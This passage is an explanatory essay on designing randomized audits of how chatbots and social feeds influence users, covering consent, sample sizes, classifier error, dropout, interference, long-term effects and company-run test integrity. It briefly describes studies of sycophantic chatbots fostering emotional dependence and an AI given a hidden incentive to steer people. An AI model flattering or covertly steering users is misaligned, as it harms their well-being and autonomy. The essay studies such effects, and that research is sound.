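That defence is plausible for download counts, but much less so for a test of whether a chatbot makes people lonely. For tests like that, researchers have found ways to ask for consent without revealing everything. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), participants agreed to talk to an AI and learned only in the debriefing that it had a hidden incentive to steer them. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) was more open with participants, who knew that they were talking to an AI and that some information might be inaccurate. Those who had heard arguments for a conspiracy received a correction before they left.

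Researchers may keep their hypothesis from participants, but they shouldn't conceal a serious risk, and in an influence audit the hypothesis is often that such a risk exists. If a consent form warns of loneliness, for example, participants learn what the auditor is looking for, and they may then notice loneliness that they would otherwise have ignored.

A consent form warning that a chatbot may make people lonelier can itself raise the loneliness they report, but random assignment removes part of this problem. If both groups read the same form and can't tell which version they have, the warning should affect both, and the difference between them will still mostly reflect the chatbot. The form could also mention several possible effects, good and bad, so that no single one stands out. Random assignment helps less when the versions are easy to tell apart, because someone whose chatbot suddenly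 praises everything they write will probably guess which group they are in.

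## How large a test must be to detect influence

The number of people an auditor should recruit depends mainly on the smallest effect the auditor wants to be able to detect. A test with too few people exposes them to a possible harm and will probably fail to detect it.

Suppose a company is considering a more agreeable version of its chatbot, and an auditor wants to know whether it increases emotional dependence. After four weeks, users in both test groups answer the questions about emotional dependence from Fang and colleagues' trial, scored from 1 to 5. Early in that trial, the average score was 1.45 and the standard deviation was 0.73.

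The auditor wants to detect an increase of 0.02 standard deviations, which is about 0.015 points on this scale. The average would rise by about that much if one user in 70 moved up a full point and nobody else changed. For a chatbot with 800 million weekly users, roughly what ChatGPT had in late 2025, one in 70 is more than 11 million people.

### The rule of thumb

Even if the two versions have the same effect, the arms' average scores will differ a little by chance. With n users in each arm, the typical size of this chance difference, called the standard error, is √(2 × variance / n), where the variance is the standard deviation squared.

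By the usual 5% threshold, a result is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, about half of all tests would miss it, because chance pushes the estimate down as often as up. For 80% of tests to find it, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors from zero, or 2.8 in total. This 80% is the test's power. Setting the effect equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

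n = 2 × 2.8² × variance / effect² ≈ 16 × variance / effect²

Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, describe a rule widely adopted in universities and industry that sets the sample size per arm at 16 times the variance, divided by the square of the effect to be detected. If we measure the effect in standard deviations, the variance is 1, so detecting an effect of 0.02 requires 16 / 0.02² = 40,000 completed surveys in each arm. If 30% of users respond, the company has to invite about 133,000 per arm.

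A 30% response rate may be optimistic. Only about 6% of the Facebook users Meta invited to the deactivation experiment clicked the invitation, and Meta didn't explain the study until they clicked. At that rate, the auditor would need more than 600,000 invitations per arm.

The same formula gives the minimum detectable effect of an existing test, which is about 4/√n standard deviations. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues had about 340 people in each arm, enough to detect an effect of roughly 0.2. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* describes a trial of 2,246 French Facebook users, which was also designed to detect effects of 0.2. Detecting an effect one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many people.

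Ibrahim and colleagues found effects of about 0.2, close to the smallest their trial could detect. In such a trial, an estimate is more likely to reach significance if chance has exaggerated it, so the true effects may be somewhat smaller.

### Using data from before the test

People who relied on the chatbot before the test will mostly still rely on it afterwards, whichever version they get. If the auditor knows their earlier scores, they can remove the variance that those scores predict. If the correlation between earlier and later scores is r, the remaining variance is 1 − r² of the original.

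In the trial by Fang and colleagues, each extra point of dependence at the first measurement predicted 0.76 extra points at the end. If the correlation between the two measurements is also about 0.76, adjusting for the first one reduces the variance by 58%, and the audit needs about 16,900 people per arm instead of 40,000. Each person has to answer two surveys instead of one, so the number of surveys per arm only falls from 40,000 to about 33,800, but far fewer people have to use a possibly harmful version.

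The first survey must come before anyone receives the new version. Fang and colleagues first measured dependence after a week of use, when the versions could already have affected it, and adjusting for a score measured that late can hide part of the effect. The company's logs from before the test cover everyone and require no survey, but they are likely to predict feelings less well. If the logs had a correlation of 0.3 with the final survey score, adjusting for them would reduce the required sample by only 9%.

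### When few users encounter the change

Many people use a chatbot for recipes or spreadsheets, where an agreeable tone may not affect them. If only half of the users in arm B encounter the changed behaviour, the average effect halves to 0.01 standard deviations. The audit then needs 160,000 completed surveys per arm, or about 533,000 invitations at a 30% response rate. If only a tenth encounter it, the audit needs 4 million completed surveys per arm.

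The auditor can avoid this dilution by studying only people who are likely to encounter the change, such as those who asked the chatbot for personal advice in the month before the test. If the effect on them is 0.02, 40,000 surveys per arm are enough again. Selecting people by what they do during the test is riskier, because the agreeable version may encourage users to discuss personal problems, and the people selected from the two arms would then no longer be alike.

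Correcting statistically for people who don't follow their assigned treatment doesn't make a small effect easier to detect. In the deactivation experiment, about 15–20% of the people paid to stay off the platform still used it on a typical day, so Allcott and colleagues scaled up their estimates to show the effect of staying away completely. This helps readers understand how large the effect is, but it increases the uncertainty by the same factor.

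Harm may also be concentrated in a few people. An average effect of 0.02 could mean that reliance rises by one standard deviation for 2% of users and stays the same for everyone else. Phang and colleagues warn that effects on such a small group may not be noticeable in a platform-wide average. If the auditor knew who these people were, the test would need only 16 of them in each arm, by the rule of thumb.

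Nobody has a list of susceptible users, but the company can recruit its heaviest users separately. If 20% of them were susceptible, the average effect among heavy users would be 0.2 standard deviations, and about 400 users per arm would be enough. The number needed would probably be higher because heavy users' scores may vary more.

Trials with assigned conversations avoid dilution too, but their results may not carry over to ordinary use. Ibrahim and colleagues had each participant complete 12 conversations on topics where uncritical validation could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Most users of a commercial chatbot will encounter less flattery on such subjects, so the average effect on them is likely to be smaller.

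Testing a more extreme version doesn't always give an auditor a larger effect to detect. Kirk and colleagues found that attachment was highest with a moderately relationship-seeking model and lower with the most relationship-seeking ones.

### Rare harms

Some harms are too rare for a survey of this size to detect. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and about 0.15% have conversations that explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent.

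The figure for attachment suits the hypothetical audit. Suppose the auditor wants to detect a relative increase of 10%, from 0.15% to 0.165% of users. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with rate p is p × (1 − p), so

n = 16 × 0.0015 × 0.9985 / 0.00015² ≈ 1.07 million users per arm

About 1,600 users in arm A would show signs of attachment. Detecting a 10% change in any rare outcome takes about this many cases, so rarer outcomes require more users. For possible psychosis or mania, at 0.07% of users, the test would need about 2.3 million users per arm.

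Unofficial Google Data Science's *Variance and significance in large-scale online services* (2016) measures how noisy an outcome is by dividing its standard deviation by its mean. For the attachment outcome, this ratio is about 26. For the dependence scores in the trial by Fang and colleagues, it is 1.6, counting from the lowest possible score. Detecting a 10% change in those scores would take about 4,200 people per arm.

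OpenAI could easily assign 2.1 million people to a test, since that is less than 0.3% of its weekly users. Surveying them would be much harder, and people in a crisis may be the least likely to answer. To detect rare harms, auditors would therefore need automatic measures that cover everyone in the test, such as software that looks for signs of distress in conversations. They would need surveys to measure beliefs and feelings, but could survey far fewer people.

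Users should consent before they receive a version that may harm them, and getting consent from so many people would also be hard. In the Facebook deactivation experiment, one in 530 invited users entered the main analysis. At that rate, a test with 2.1 million participants would require more than a billion invitations, more than the number of people who use ChatGPT in a week. More people would presumably agree to try a chatbot than to leave Facebook, but even a rate ten times as high would require over 100 million invitations. Auditors will probably have to study most rare harms by reanalysing the company's past tests, or by testing changes that are likely to reduce the harm.

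Auditors should calculate the sample size in users even when the outcome comes from conversations. One person's conversations tend to resemble each other, so ten from the same user provide less information than one from each of ten users. Zhou and colleagues describe a test that would have taken one week without this correlation, but needed four weeks once they accounted for it.

### Errors in automatic labels

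The software that labels conversations makes mistakes, which matter most when the outcome is rare. OpenAI compares this to medical testing. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Suppose a classifier catches 80% of the users with heightened attachment and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. In arm A it would flag 0.220% of users, and nearly half of those flags would be false. If true attachment rises by 10% in arm B, the flagged share rises to only 0.232%. Because the difference is now smaller and noisier, the test needs about 2.4 million users per arm instead of 1.07 million.

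A larger sample can compensate for these errors only if they are equally common in both arms. In this example, a rise in false flags from 0.1% to 0.112% in arm B would look almost the same as a real 10% increase, even if no user had become more attached.

This could easily happen in a test of chatbots. Phang and colleagues note that many of their classifiers evaluate the model's replies, so an engaging model may trigger them whatever the user does. They also counted a conversation as positive if the classifier flagged even one message or exchange in it. This makes false positives more likely in long conversations, and an agreeable chatbot may well have longer ones.

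An auditor should therefore classify only what users write and adjust for the length of the conversation. To estimate the classifier's error rates for each version, the auditor should also have people label a random sample of that version's conversations, including ones the classifier did not flag. The labelers should not know which version a user had. Human labels are imperfect too. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether a model's response to a sensitive conversation was desirable, they agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

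### Unequal dropout

Surveys have a similar problem if different kinds of people answer in the two arms. Suppose the agreeable chatbot has no effect on reliance, but some people who are already attached to it stay in the study because they enjoy the flattery. If they make up an extra 2% of the respondents in arm B and score one standard deviation above average, the average in that arm rises by 0.02 standard deviations, which would look exactly like the effect the auditor wanted to detect. Recruiting more people would only make the false result look more certain.

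In the Facebook deactivation experiment, 91% of the people who deactivated their accounts for six weeks completed the final survey, compared with 89% of the control group. Allcott and colleagues checked for bias and thought it was unlikely to be substantial. But an audit trying to detect an effect of 0.02 can tolerate much less bias.

An auditor can calculate the worst-case bias from dropout by removing the surplus respondents from the arm with the higher response rate, first assuming that they had the highest scores, then the lowest. With response rates of 91% and 89% and a bell-shaped distribution of scores, this moves the estimate by about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. The true bias is probably much smaller, but the auditor can't use this check to rule out dropout as the explanation for an effect of 0.02.

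Ibrahim and colleagues lost 15.7% of the people in their chatbot groups and found no significant difference in dropout between the groups. This is reassuring, but a trial of that size could have missed a difference of a few percentage points. The best protection against bias from dropout is to keep more people in the study, for example by paying them to finish, and to try harder to reach a random sample of those who leave.

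### Many outcomes, subgroups and early checks

Testing more outcomes raises the chance of a false positive. If an auditor tests 20 unrelated outcomes and the chatbot affects none of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one result will be significant at the 5% level.

The deactivation experiment also measured people's moods. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports that leaving Instagram improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.041 standard deviations. Before adjustment for the project's 61 outcomes, the p-value was 0.016, meaning that if there were no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large in 1.6% of tests. After adjustment, the figure was 0.14, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

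The first figure applies to someone who had planned to study only mood, and the second to someone who looks through all 61 results for anything notable. An auditor should therefore name one main outcome in advance. With 20 outcomes instead, a simple correction that divides the 5% threshold by 20 would raise the required sample from 40,000 to about 75,000 per arm.

Subgroups raise the same issue and are also smaller. If teenagers make up 5% of the sample, the audit has only 2,000 of them in each arm and can reliably detect only effects of about 0.09 standard deviations or more. To detect a difference of 0.02 standard deviations between the effects on two equal halves of the sample, such as men and women, the auditor would need 160,000 people per arm.

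Allcott and colleagues found that the Instagram effect seemed to come from women under 25, but they had not planned this analysis in advance. The finding is a good reason to recruit many young women for the next study, but it is not yet firm evidence about them. Ibrahim and colleagues planned in advance to check whether sycophancy affected people with weaker social networks more, and found no sign that it did. Their trial was barely large enough to detect the overall effects, so it could easily have missed such a difference.

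The stricter thresholds for repeated checks need not make the test much larger. One common method requires very strong evidence at the early checks and uses a threshold close to the usual 5% at the last one. With five checks, it increases the maximum sample size by only about 3%. If a test stops early, the auditor should warn readers that the estimate is probably too high, because tests are more likely to stop when chance has exaggerated the effect.

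### Reporting a result that is not significant

*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises the trial by Fang and colleagues as finding no significant effect of the assigned conditions. The small differences they reported between voice and text came from an analysis that held usage time constant. A company could cite this summary as evidence that a chatbot's design doesn't affect its users' well-being.

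The trial was too small to support that claim. With about 327 people using each of the text and voice versions, a simple comparison could reliably detect only effects of 0.22 standard deviations or larger, eleven times the effect in the hypothetical audit. A non-significant result means only that the data are compatible with no effect, and they may be equally compatible with a harmful one.

An auditor should instead set a harm threshold before the test and compare the confidence interval with it. Statisticians call this approach equivalence testing, or non-inferiority testing when only harm matters. If the threshold is 0.02 standard deviations and each arm has 40,000 completed surveys, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.014 on either side of the estimate:

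| Estimated increase in reliance | 95% confidence interval | What the auditor should report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | −0.011 to 0.017 | Any increase is probably below the threshold |
| 0.010 | −0.004 to 0.024 | The test can't settle the question |
| 0.018 | 0.004 to 0.032 | Reliance rose, but perhaps by less than the threshold |
| 0.036 | 0.022 to 0.050 | Reliance rose by more than the threshold |

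Neither of the first two results is statistically significant, but only the first is good evidence that the new version is safe by this standard. If the version truly has no effect, a test of this size has about an 80% chance of showing that any increase is below the threshold.

Passing a product only when the whole interval is below the threshold also gives the company a reason to run a test large enough to be precise. If a product passed whenever the audit found no significant harm, the company would benefit from a small, badly run test.

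Meta's election experiments show why the choice of threshold matters. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on hostility between the parties. Allcott and colleagues estimated that leaving Facebook reduced this hostility by 0.031 standard deviations, about a quarter of that size. The interval ran from 0.062 to almost zero, and the result was not significant after correction. Both papers describe their estimates as precise, which they are compared with most research on social media.

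But Allcott and colleagues also cite an estimate that hostility between the parties has grown by an average of 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. Their interval includes a reduction equal to about three years of that growth, and the limit reported by Nyhan and colleagues equals nearly six years of it. A regulator might reasonably consider either amount important. The regulator should set the threshold, rather than the company, because a generous threshold would allow almost any product to pass.

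## What a comparison of randomly assigned users leaves out

A larger sample makes an estimate more precise, but that is little help if the test estimates the wrong thing. An A/B test can miss effects that reach both groups, effects that appear only after the test ends, effects that both versions share, and effects on people who aren't in the test.

### When one user's version affects other users

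Suppose a new feed makes someone 2 points angrier on some scale when everyone else keeps the old feed. But angry people write angry posts, and their friends read them. If everyone had the new feed, these posts would add another 8 points, for a total increase of 10.

The company tests the feed on a random half of its users. About half of each person's friends now have the new feed, so people in both arms get half of the spillover:

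| Situation | Effect of own feed | Spillover from others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, arm A (old feed) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Test, arm B (new feed) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Everyone has the old feed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone has the new feed | 2 | 8 | 10 |

The test shows an increase of 2 points, a fifth of what a launch would cause, because one user's outcome depends on which version other users have. Statisticians call this interference. Testing ten times as many users would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be 2 points.

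*Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (Felton, 2026) argues that, for this reason, small effects in trials where individuals quit social media are poor evidence that it hasn't harmed teenagers as a group. A girl who quits may still see posts on her friends' phones, pick up their low mood, or miss the plans they make online. These examples are hypothetical, but *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of such effects among college students. TikTok and Instagram made the students better off by the standard measure, which takes other people's use as given. The result became negative when the researchers included the platforms' effects on non-users.

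*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) predicts that interference will make effects look smaller than they are, but it can also make them look larger. In an experiment described in *Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020), Facebook ranked job listings with few applications higher and counted applications to jobs that nobody had yet applied for. The estimated increase in these applications was 71.8% when Facebook assigned individual users, but 49.7% when it assigned whole commuting areas. With individual assignment, once someone in the test group had applied for a job, a later application from the control group no longer counted, which made the control group look worse. Similarly, *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2020) attributes about a third of the estimated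 effect of an Airbnb fee change to interference between listings. An auditor therefore has to work out how interference would affect an estimate before calling it a minimum.

Assigning whole communities or regions can keep most of the people who influence each other in the same arm. Facebook tried both this and individual assignment when it tested a new way to reply to Stories, its short-lived posts. Viewers with the new design sent about 24% fewer emoji replies. When Facebook assigned individuals, the people who posted Stories showed no detectable change in the emoji replies they received, because their viewers were in both arms. When it assigned clusters of people who often interacted, posters in the clusters with the new design received 6.4% fewer. This was probably still far below the effect of a full launch, after which replies sent and received should fall by about the same percentage,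 since every reply sent is also received. The clusters contained only about 40% of the interactions between users.

Cluster assignment also needs many more people, because members of a community resemble each other. With m users in each cluster, it multiplies the variance of the estimate by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the intra-cluster correlation, the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between clusters. With 1,000 users per cluster and a correlation of only 0.01, the variance is 1 + 999 × 0.01 ≈ 11 times as large. A test that needed 40,000 completed surveys per arm would now need about 440,000, from 440 communities. Surveying 10,000 people in each community instead of 1,000 would reduce the variance by only another 8%, so the auditor needs more communities rather than more people in each.

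ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), an entry in a register of clinical trials, describes an experiment of this kind in Bradford, England. The researchers plan to assign 30 to 36 school year groups, with about 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15. In half the groups, an app will limit social media to an hour a day and block it at night for six weeks. Friends in the same year group will therefore be assigned together. Some interference will remain, because each school has year groups in both arms of the trial and pupils may have friends or siblings in other years.

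Complete isolation would also distort the results. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) reports platform tests that kept each arm's viewers and creators separate from those in other arms. Creators had a smaller audience for their new posts, and they posted 2.4% to 3.6% less. Such a test partly measures the effect of the isolation itself.

Interference should be weaker for chatbots, because a conversation with one involves no other users, but it doesn't disappear. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that had ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for two weeks. Some turned to friends, relatives or colleagues for help instead. This suggests that when your friend asks a chatbot for a recipe, you may miss a conversation with them, whichever version of the chatbot you use.

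The two arms can also influence each other through training. Brennan and Lin (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, confirmed in a large test on a global recommender system that two algorithms' results change when each learns from data the other generated. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) gives the example of an algorithm that promotes recent posts. The control algorithm also learns about recent posts from the clicks of that algorithm's users, so the control group gets some of the treatment. The same could happen if a company retrained both versions of a chatbot on ratings from all its users during a test. Separating the data prevents this but leaves each algorithm with less to learn from. A short test of two models that are not retrained while it runs also avoids the problem.

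An ordinary A/B test of a chatbot's tone can give a reasonable estimate of how the tone affects the user's own mood. An A/B test of a feed estimates what happens to one person whose feed changes while most other people's stay the same. That estimate is useful to someone deciding whether to switch feeds, but it isn't enough to rule out that the feed has polarised a country.

### Effects that take longer than the test

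*Evaluating for the long term* cites a finding that most experiments at 13 organisations lasted two weeks or less. That is often long enough for a company's own purposes. At Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months in 95% of 200 tests.

The size of an effect is less stable than its direction. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), from Microsoft, describes how people may try a feature because it is new and then lose interest, or use it more as they get used to it. At Pinterest, a change to notification badges initially raised the number of daily users by 7%, but the effect later fell to 2.5%. Other effects grow over time. According to *Evaluating for the long term*, a change in how social media ranks content takes about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily use. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a two-week test measures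 just over a quarter of it.

Early effects rarely reverse completely, but some have done so after changes to the quality of content, which auditors are likely to study. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some of the quality signals from its ranking, including those that demoted clickbait. These users were more active by most measures after a month but less active after two years. YouTube saw a similar pattern when it demoted videos it classed as "trashy". Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the comparison group after three months. An auditor who saw only the early results would have thought that reducing low-quality content conflicted with keeping users.

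These tests measured use of the product, and there is much less evidence about how effects on beliefs and feelings develop. A company can check its short-term measures of engagement against the few long experiments it has run, but an auditor has almost no data for checking whether this month's loneliness predicts next year's. Even for engagement, long tests of a single change are uncommon because they are expensive. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) found only two at WeChat's search service during the period it covers. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that several platforms have kept some users on a chronological feed for months or years, but measured the effects only on the people viewing the feed, not on those who post or on other users.

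People also change what they ask a chatbot as they learn what it can do. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) shows how this can make the better of two models look worse. Suppose 100 people ask each model for a routine email. Both models produce a usable draft 90% of the time, but model A's drafts are usually bland and model B's are usually excellent. Most of B's users are impressed and next ask for help with a difficult, sensitive email, while most of A's users ask for another routine one.

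| Second request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine requests | 80 | 10 |
| Usable drafts for routine requests | 90% | 90% |
| Difficult requests | 10 | 80 |
| Usable drafts for difficult requests | 30% | 70% |
| Usable drafts overall | 83% | 72% |

Model B would score lower in an A/B test even though it is at least as good at both tasks. In an influence audit, a chatbot that people trust may similarly get more questions about suicide or divorce, so more of its conversations may end badly even if it handles each kind of question better. Li recommends reporting the mix of requests along with the results for each type. An auditor should still report the overall effect on users, because leading people to bring it harder problems is one way a chatbot influences them.

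A chatbot's memory may slow its effects on users further. At the start of a test, a new version has only the history that users built up with the old one. An attachment that depends on months of shared history can't appear in a three-week test.

Longer tests allow time for these effects, but the product rarely stays the same for that long. Meta, for example, made emergency changes to its ranking during the 2020 election study. *Evaluating for the long term* notes that a ranking algorithm can also change without any work by engineers, because it keeps learning from new data. After a year, the auditor has measured the effect of a series of versions and can't easily tell which of them mattered. Freezing the model would solve this, but the company might no longer offer that model by the end of the test.

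Harm that appears in a short test is real, although it may fade, and a regulator doesn't need to wait a year before acting on it. A short test that finds no harm supports a conclusion only about the weeks it covered. A long holdout can show the total effect of a company's changes on users, even when it can't identify which change was responsible.

### Effects that both versions share

If a warm chatbot and a cool one make people equally lonely, a test that compares them will find no difference in loneliness. To learn how AI affects people compared with no AI, auditors need a group that goes without it.

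Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services so that people couldn't switch to a competitor. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, and two weeks after the ban ended, that group was still less lonely by 0.16 standard deviations. It also had more in-person contact. The researchers detected no effect on emotional state or broader well-being.

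About 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. If people ask a chatbot for practical help instead of a friend, a test comparing two tones of voice could not detect that change, because both versions of the chatbot answer the question.

Uneven dropout makes the result less certain than the design might suggest. In the 14-day group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% in the one-day group, perhaps because the first group could earn an $80 bonus and the second only $5.71. Without further adjustment, this gap could in the worst case shift an estimate by about 0.25 standard deviations, more than twice the effect on loneliness during the ban. The bias is probably much smaller, because Zhao and colleagues adjusted for participants' earlier scores and got similar results when they weighted the data to allow for dropout. The result is also less certain because participants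 knew what they had given up, as in Meta's deactivation experiment.

A company would find this experiment hard to run alone, because it can withhold only its own product. If OpenAI locked a random group out of ChatGPT, many people in it would switch to Gemini or Claude. The test would then compare ChatGPT with a mixture of other chatbots and no chatbot. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) estimates that, even in a brief experiment, 13% of participants who were supposed to complete a task without AI used it anyway. An auditor should at least ask people in both groups what other AI tools they used.

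People may also refuse to take part. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers by forbidding its use on randomly chosen tasks. Some developers declined to join because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had kept tasks out of the study that they didn't want to do without it. METR concluded that its data no longer measured AI's effect reliably. An influence audit that withholds chatbots could miss the people who depend on chatbots most.

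Randomised encouragement is a gentler alternative. The researchers offer a chatbot to a random group, or remind that group to use it, and nobody has to give anything up. If the offer affects people only by making them use the chatbot, then

effect of use = effect of the offer ÷ increase in use caused by the offer

For example, if an offer raises use by 20 percentage points and average loneliness by 0.01 standard deviations, the effect on the people it persuaded to use the product is 0.01 ÷ 0.20 = 0.05 standard deviations. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), researchers offered a chatbot to randomly chosen patients, and 17.1% used it. The estimated effects of using it, including more diagnostic tests, were about five times those of the offer.

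This estimate describes only people who use a chatbot because of the offer. It leaves out enthusiasts who would have used one anyway and people who ignore the offer. The method also needs people who don't already use AI much, and Zhao and colleagues point out that there are fewer of them every year. Researchers also can't assume that giving up AI reverses the effects of starting to use it. Felton makes this point about social media, where people may keep comparing themselves with others long after they quit. In the X feed study, switching the algorithm on had an effect that switching it off did not reverse.

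A comparison of two versions is still enough for many decisions. If the warmer chatbot makes people lonelier than the current one, a regulator has a reason to object to its release. But if the two versions have the same effect, the company can't claim that either is safe.

### People the test doesn't include

Trials that can compare using AI with not using it depend on volunteers, as Meta's deactivation experiment did. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users, but only 1,250 met their criteria, which included being willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The effect on loneliness was larger for people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, though it didn't depend on how many minutes a day they used it. A trial's result can therefore depend on which kinds of users volunteer.

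An ordinary A/B test doesn't need volunteers, but it includes only people who open the product while the test is running. *Evaluating for the long term* warns that short tests overrepresent very active users and miss anyone who stays away. Some of those people may have left because the product harmed them.

Suppose 1,000 people join a platform, and its feed makes 100 of them more depressed by 1 point each. The average effect is 0.1 points. If 80 of those 100 people then leave, a test on the remaining 920 users includes only 20 who are susceptible, and the average effect falls to about 0.02 points. The platform now looks much safer, although its feed hasn't changed. An auditor can avoid this by assigning people to versions of the feed when they first sign up and continuing to survey them after they leave, if they have agreed to be contacted.

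Studies of adults can't establish what a product does to children, who may respond differently. The Bradford trial will provide some evidence about social media, but its participants must have regular use of a smartphone and speak and read English. Language matters even more for chatbots, because a company may have trained and tested its safeguards mostly in English. A company's worldwide test can include every language, but the auditor would have to recruit enough speakers of a less common language, such as Maltese, to analyse them separately.

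Leaving groups out of a test limits how far an auditor can extend its findings, but it doesn't invalidate a finding of harm among the current adult users who were tested. A finding of no harm also applies only to the kinds of people who were in the test, so a regulator that wants to protect teenagers should not accept a test of adults as evidence about them.

### When the algorithm chooses who sees each version

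Outsiders can already use one kind of company testing system without special permission, because anyone can pay to compare adverts on Meta's platforms. A researcher might use it to find out which of two political messages is more persuasive. Meta randomly decides which advert each user is eligible to see, but its algorithm then chooses which eligible users see it. This can lead to "divergent delivery", where an advert about pensions goes mostly to older people and one about student debt to younger people. Since the test counts only responses linked to seeing an advert, the researcher then compares different age groups as well as different messages.

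*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) measured how common divergent delivery is in 181,890 Meta advertising tests. Four of the five authors work for Meta, at least part-time, which gave them access to data that outsiders don't have. They compared the adverts' audiences on age, gender, activity and the numerical profile that Meta uses to target adverts. In 22% of the comparisons, the audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations. Many advertisers had chosen different budgets or target groups for the adverts in a test, but audiences still differed among tests where these settings matched.

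Meta also offers "Lift" tests, which compare an advert with no advert. The algorithm selects people the same way in both groups, and Meta removes the advert for the control group just before it would appear. The analysis counts outcomes for everyone in each group, whether or not they saw the advert. In 3,204 of these tests, only 0.16% of the differences between the groups exceeded 0.2 standard deviations. An influence audit should likewise compare everyone assigned to each version, rather than selecting people by what they do during the test.

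Researchers who need to compare two adverts can reduce the problem. Burtch and colleagues recommend using identical budgets, audiences, schedules and placements, and telling Meta to reach as many people as possible rather than those most likely to respond. They found no sign of imbalance in past tests with such settings, but there were only 20 of them. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), which used adverts to study the influence of social media comments, took similar precautions. Its campaign also ran for several weeks with a budget large enough to reach nearly everyone in the chosen area, so the algorithm could leave out few people.

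Outsiders can check only whether the audiences match on age and gender, and audiences that match on both may still differ in other ways. If the audiences differ, a campaign can still learn from the test which advert will get more clicks when Meta delivers it, but not which message is more persuasive.

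## How outsiders could trust a test that the company runs

An auditor who uses a company's testing system relies on the company to assign the users, deliver the versions and record what happens. The company could distort the result at six points, deliberately or by mistake, so trustworthy independence requires six controls:

| Control | How the company could bias the result | Check |
|---|---|---|
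| Question | Refuse questions about the harms it expects to find | Public list of refused questions |
| Versions | Choose a weak comparison, or change a version during the test | Comparison set by the regulator; frozen, logged versions; record of other changes |
| Assignment | Pick a split of users that favours its product | Seed from the auditor; trial with identical arms; arm-size check |
| Measurement | Lose or mislabel inconvenient records | Surveys run by the auditor; accounts with known activity |
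| Analysis | Try many analyses and report the best | Registered plan; auditor's code in a secure environment |
| Publication | Delay or block the results | Written right to publish |

### The question and the versions

A company might agree to test whether a warmer chatbot changes political opinions but refuse to test whether it makes people lonely. Even if the company reports the first test honestly, outsiders learn nothing about loneliness. If the auditor publishes every question it proposed, readers can at least see which ones the company refused.

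Before anyone enters the test, the auditor should register a public plan with the main outcome, the versions being compared, the harm threshold, the dates, the stopping rule and the grounds for excluding users. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for randomised trial protocols, also calls for protocols to state who has authority over the design, analysis and reporting. Published papers often leave this out. In *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, a study of trials of cholesterol-lowering statins, only 20 of the 95 trials with declared industry funding disclosed the sponsor's role.

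The regulator should choose which version the company's chatbot is compared with, because almost any chatbot looks restrained next to a more flattering one. Adding an older version as a second comparison would help show whether the current product is already harmful.

Both versions must then stay unchanged during the test. For a chatbot, the company can freeze the model, its hidden instructions and its safety filters, and give the auditor a hash of each file. If anyone changed a file, its hash would change, so the auditor could detect the change without seeing the file's contents. But the hash doesn't prove that the company's servers are using that file. To check, the auditor could use ordinary-looking accounts to send both versions the same prompts throughout the test and see whether the pattern of answers shifts. A feed that normally keeps learning would become a different product if it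 were frozen, so the company should log each update instead.

The company also needs to record any other changes it makes during the test, so that the auditor knows about anything like Meta's emergency measures in 2020. Other A/B tests are usually less of a problem. Microsoft has hundreds running every day and finds they rarely interfere with one another. The record should still list them, because a company could run a supposedly separate test only on people in arm B.

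### Random assignment

Assignment is the easiest step to verify, because a hash function always gives the same output for the same input. An auditor who has the list of user IDs and the seed (the text or number that the company combines with each ID before hashing) can work out which arm each user belongs in.

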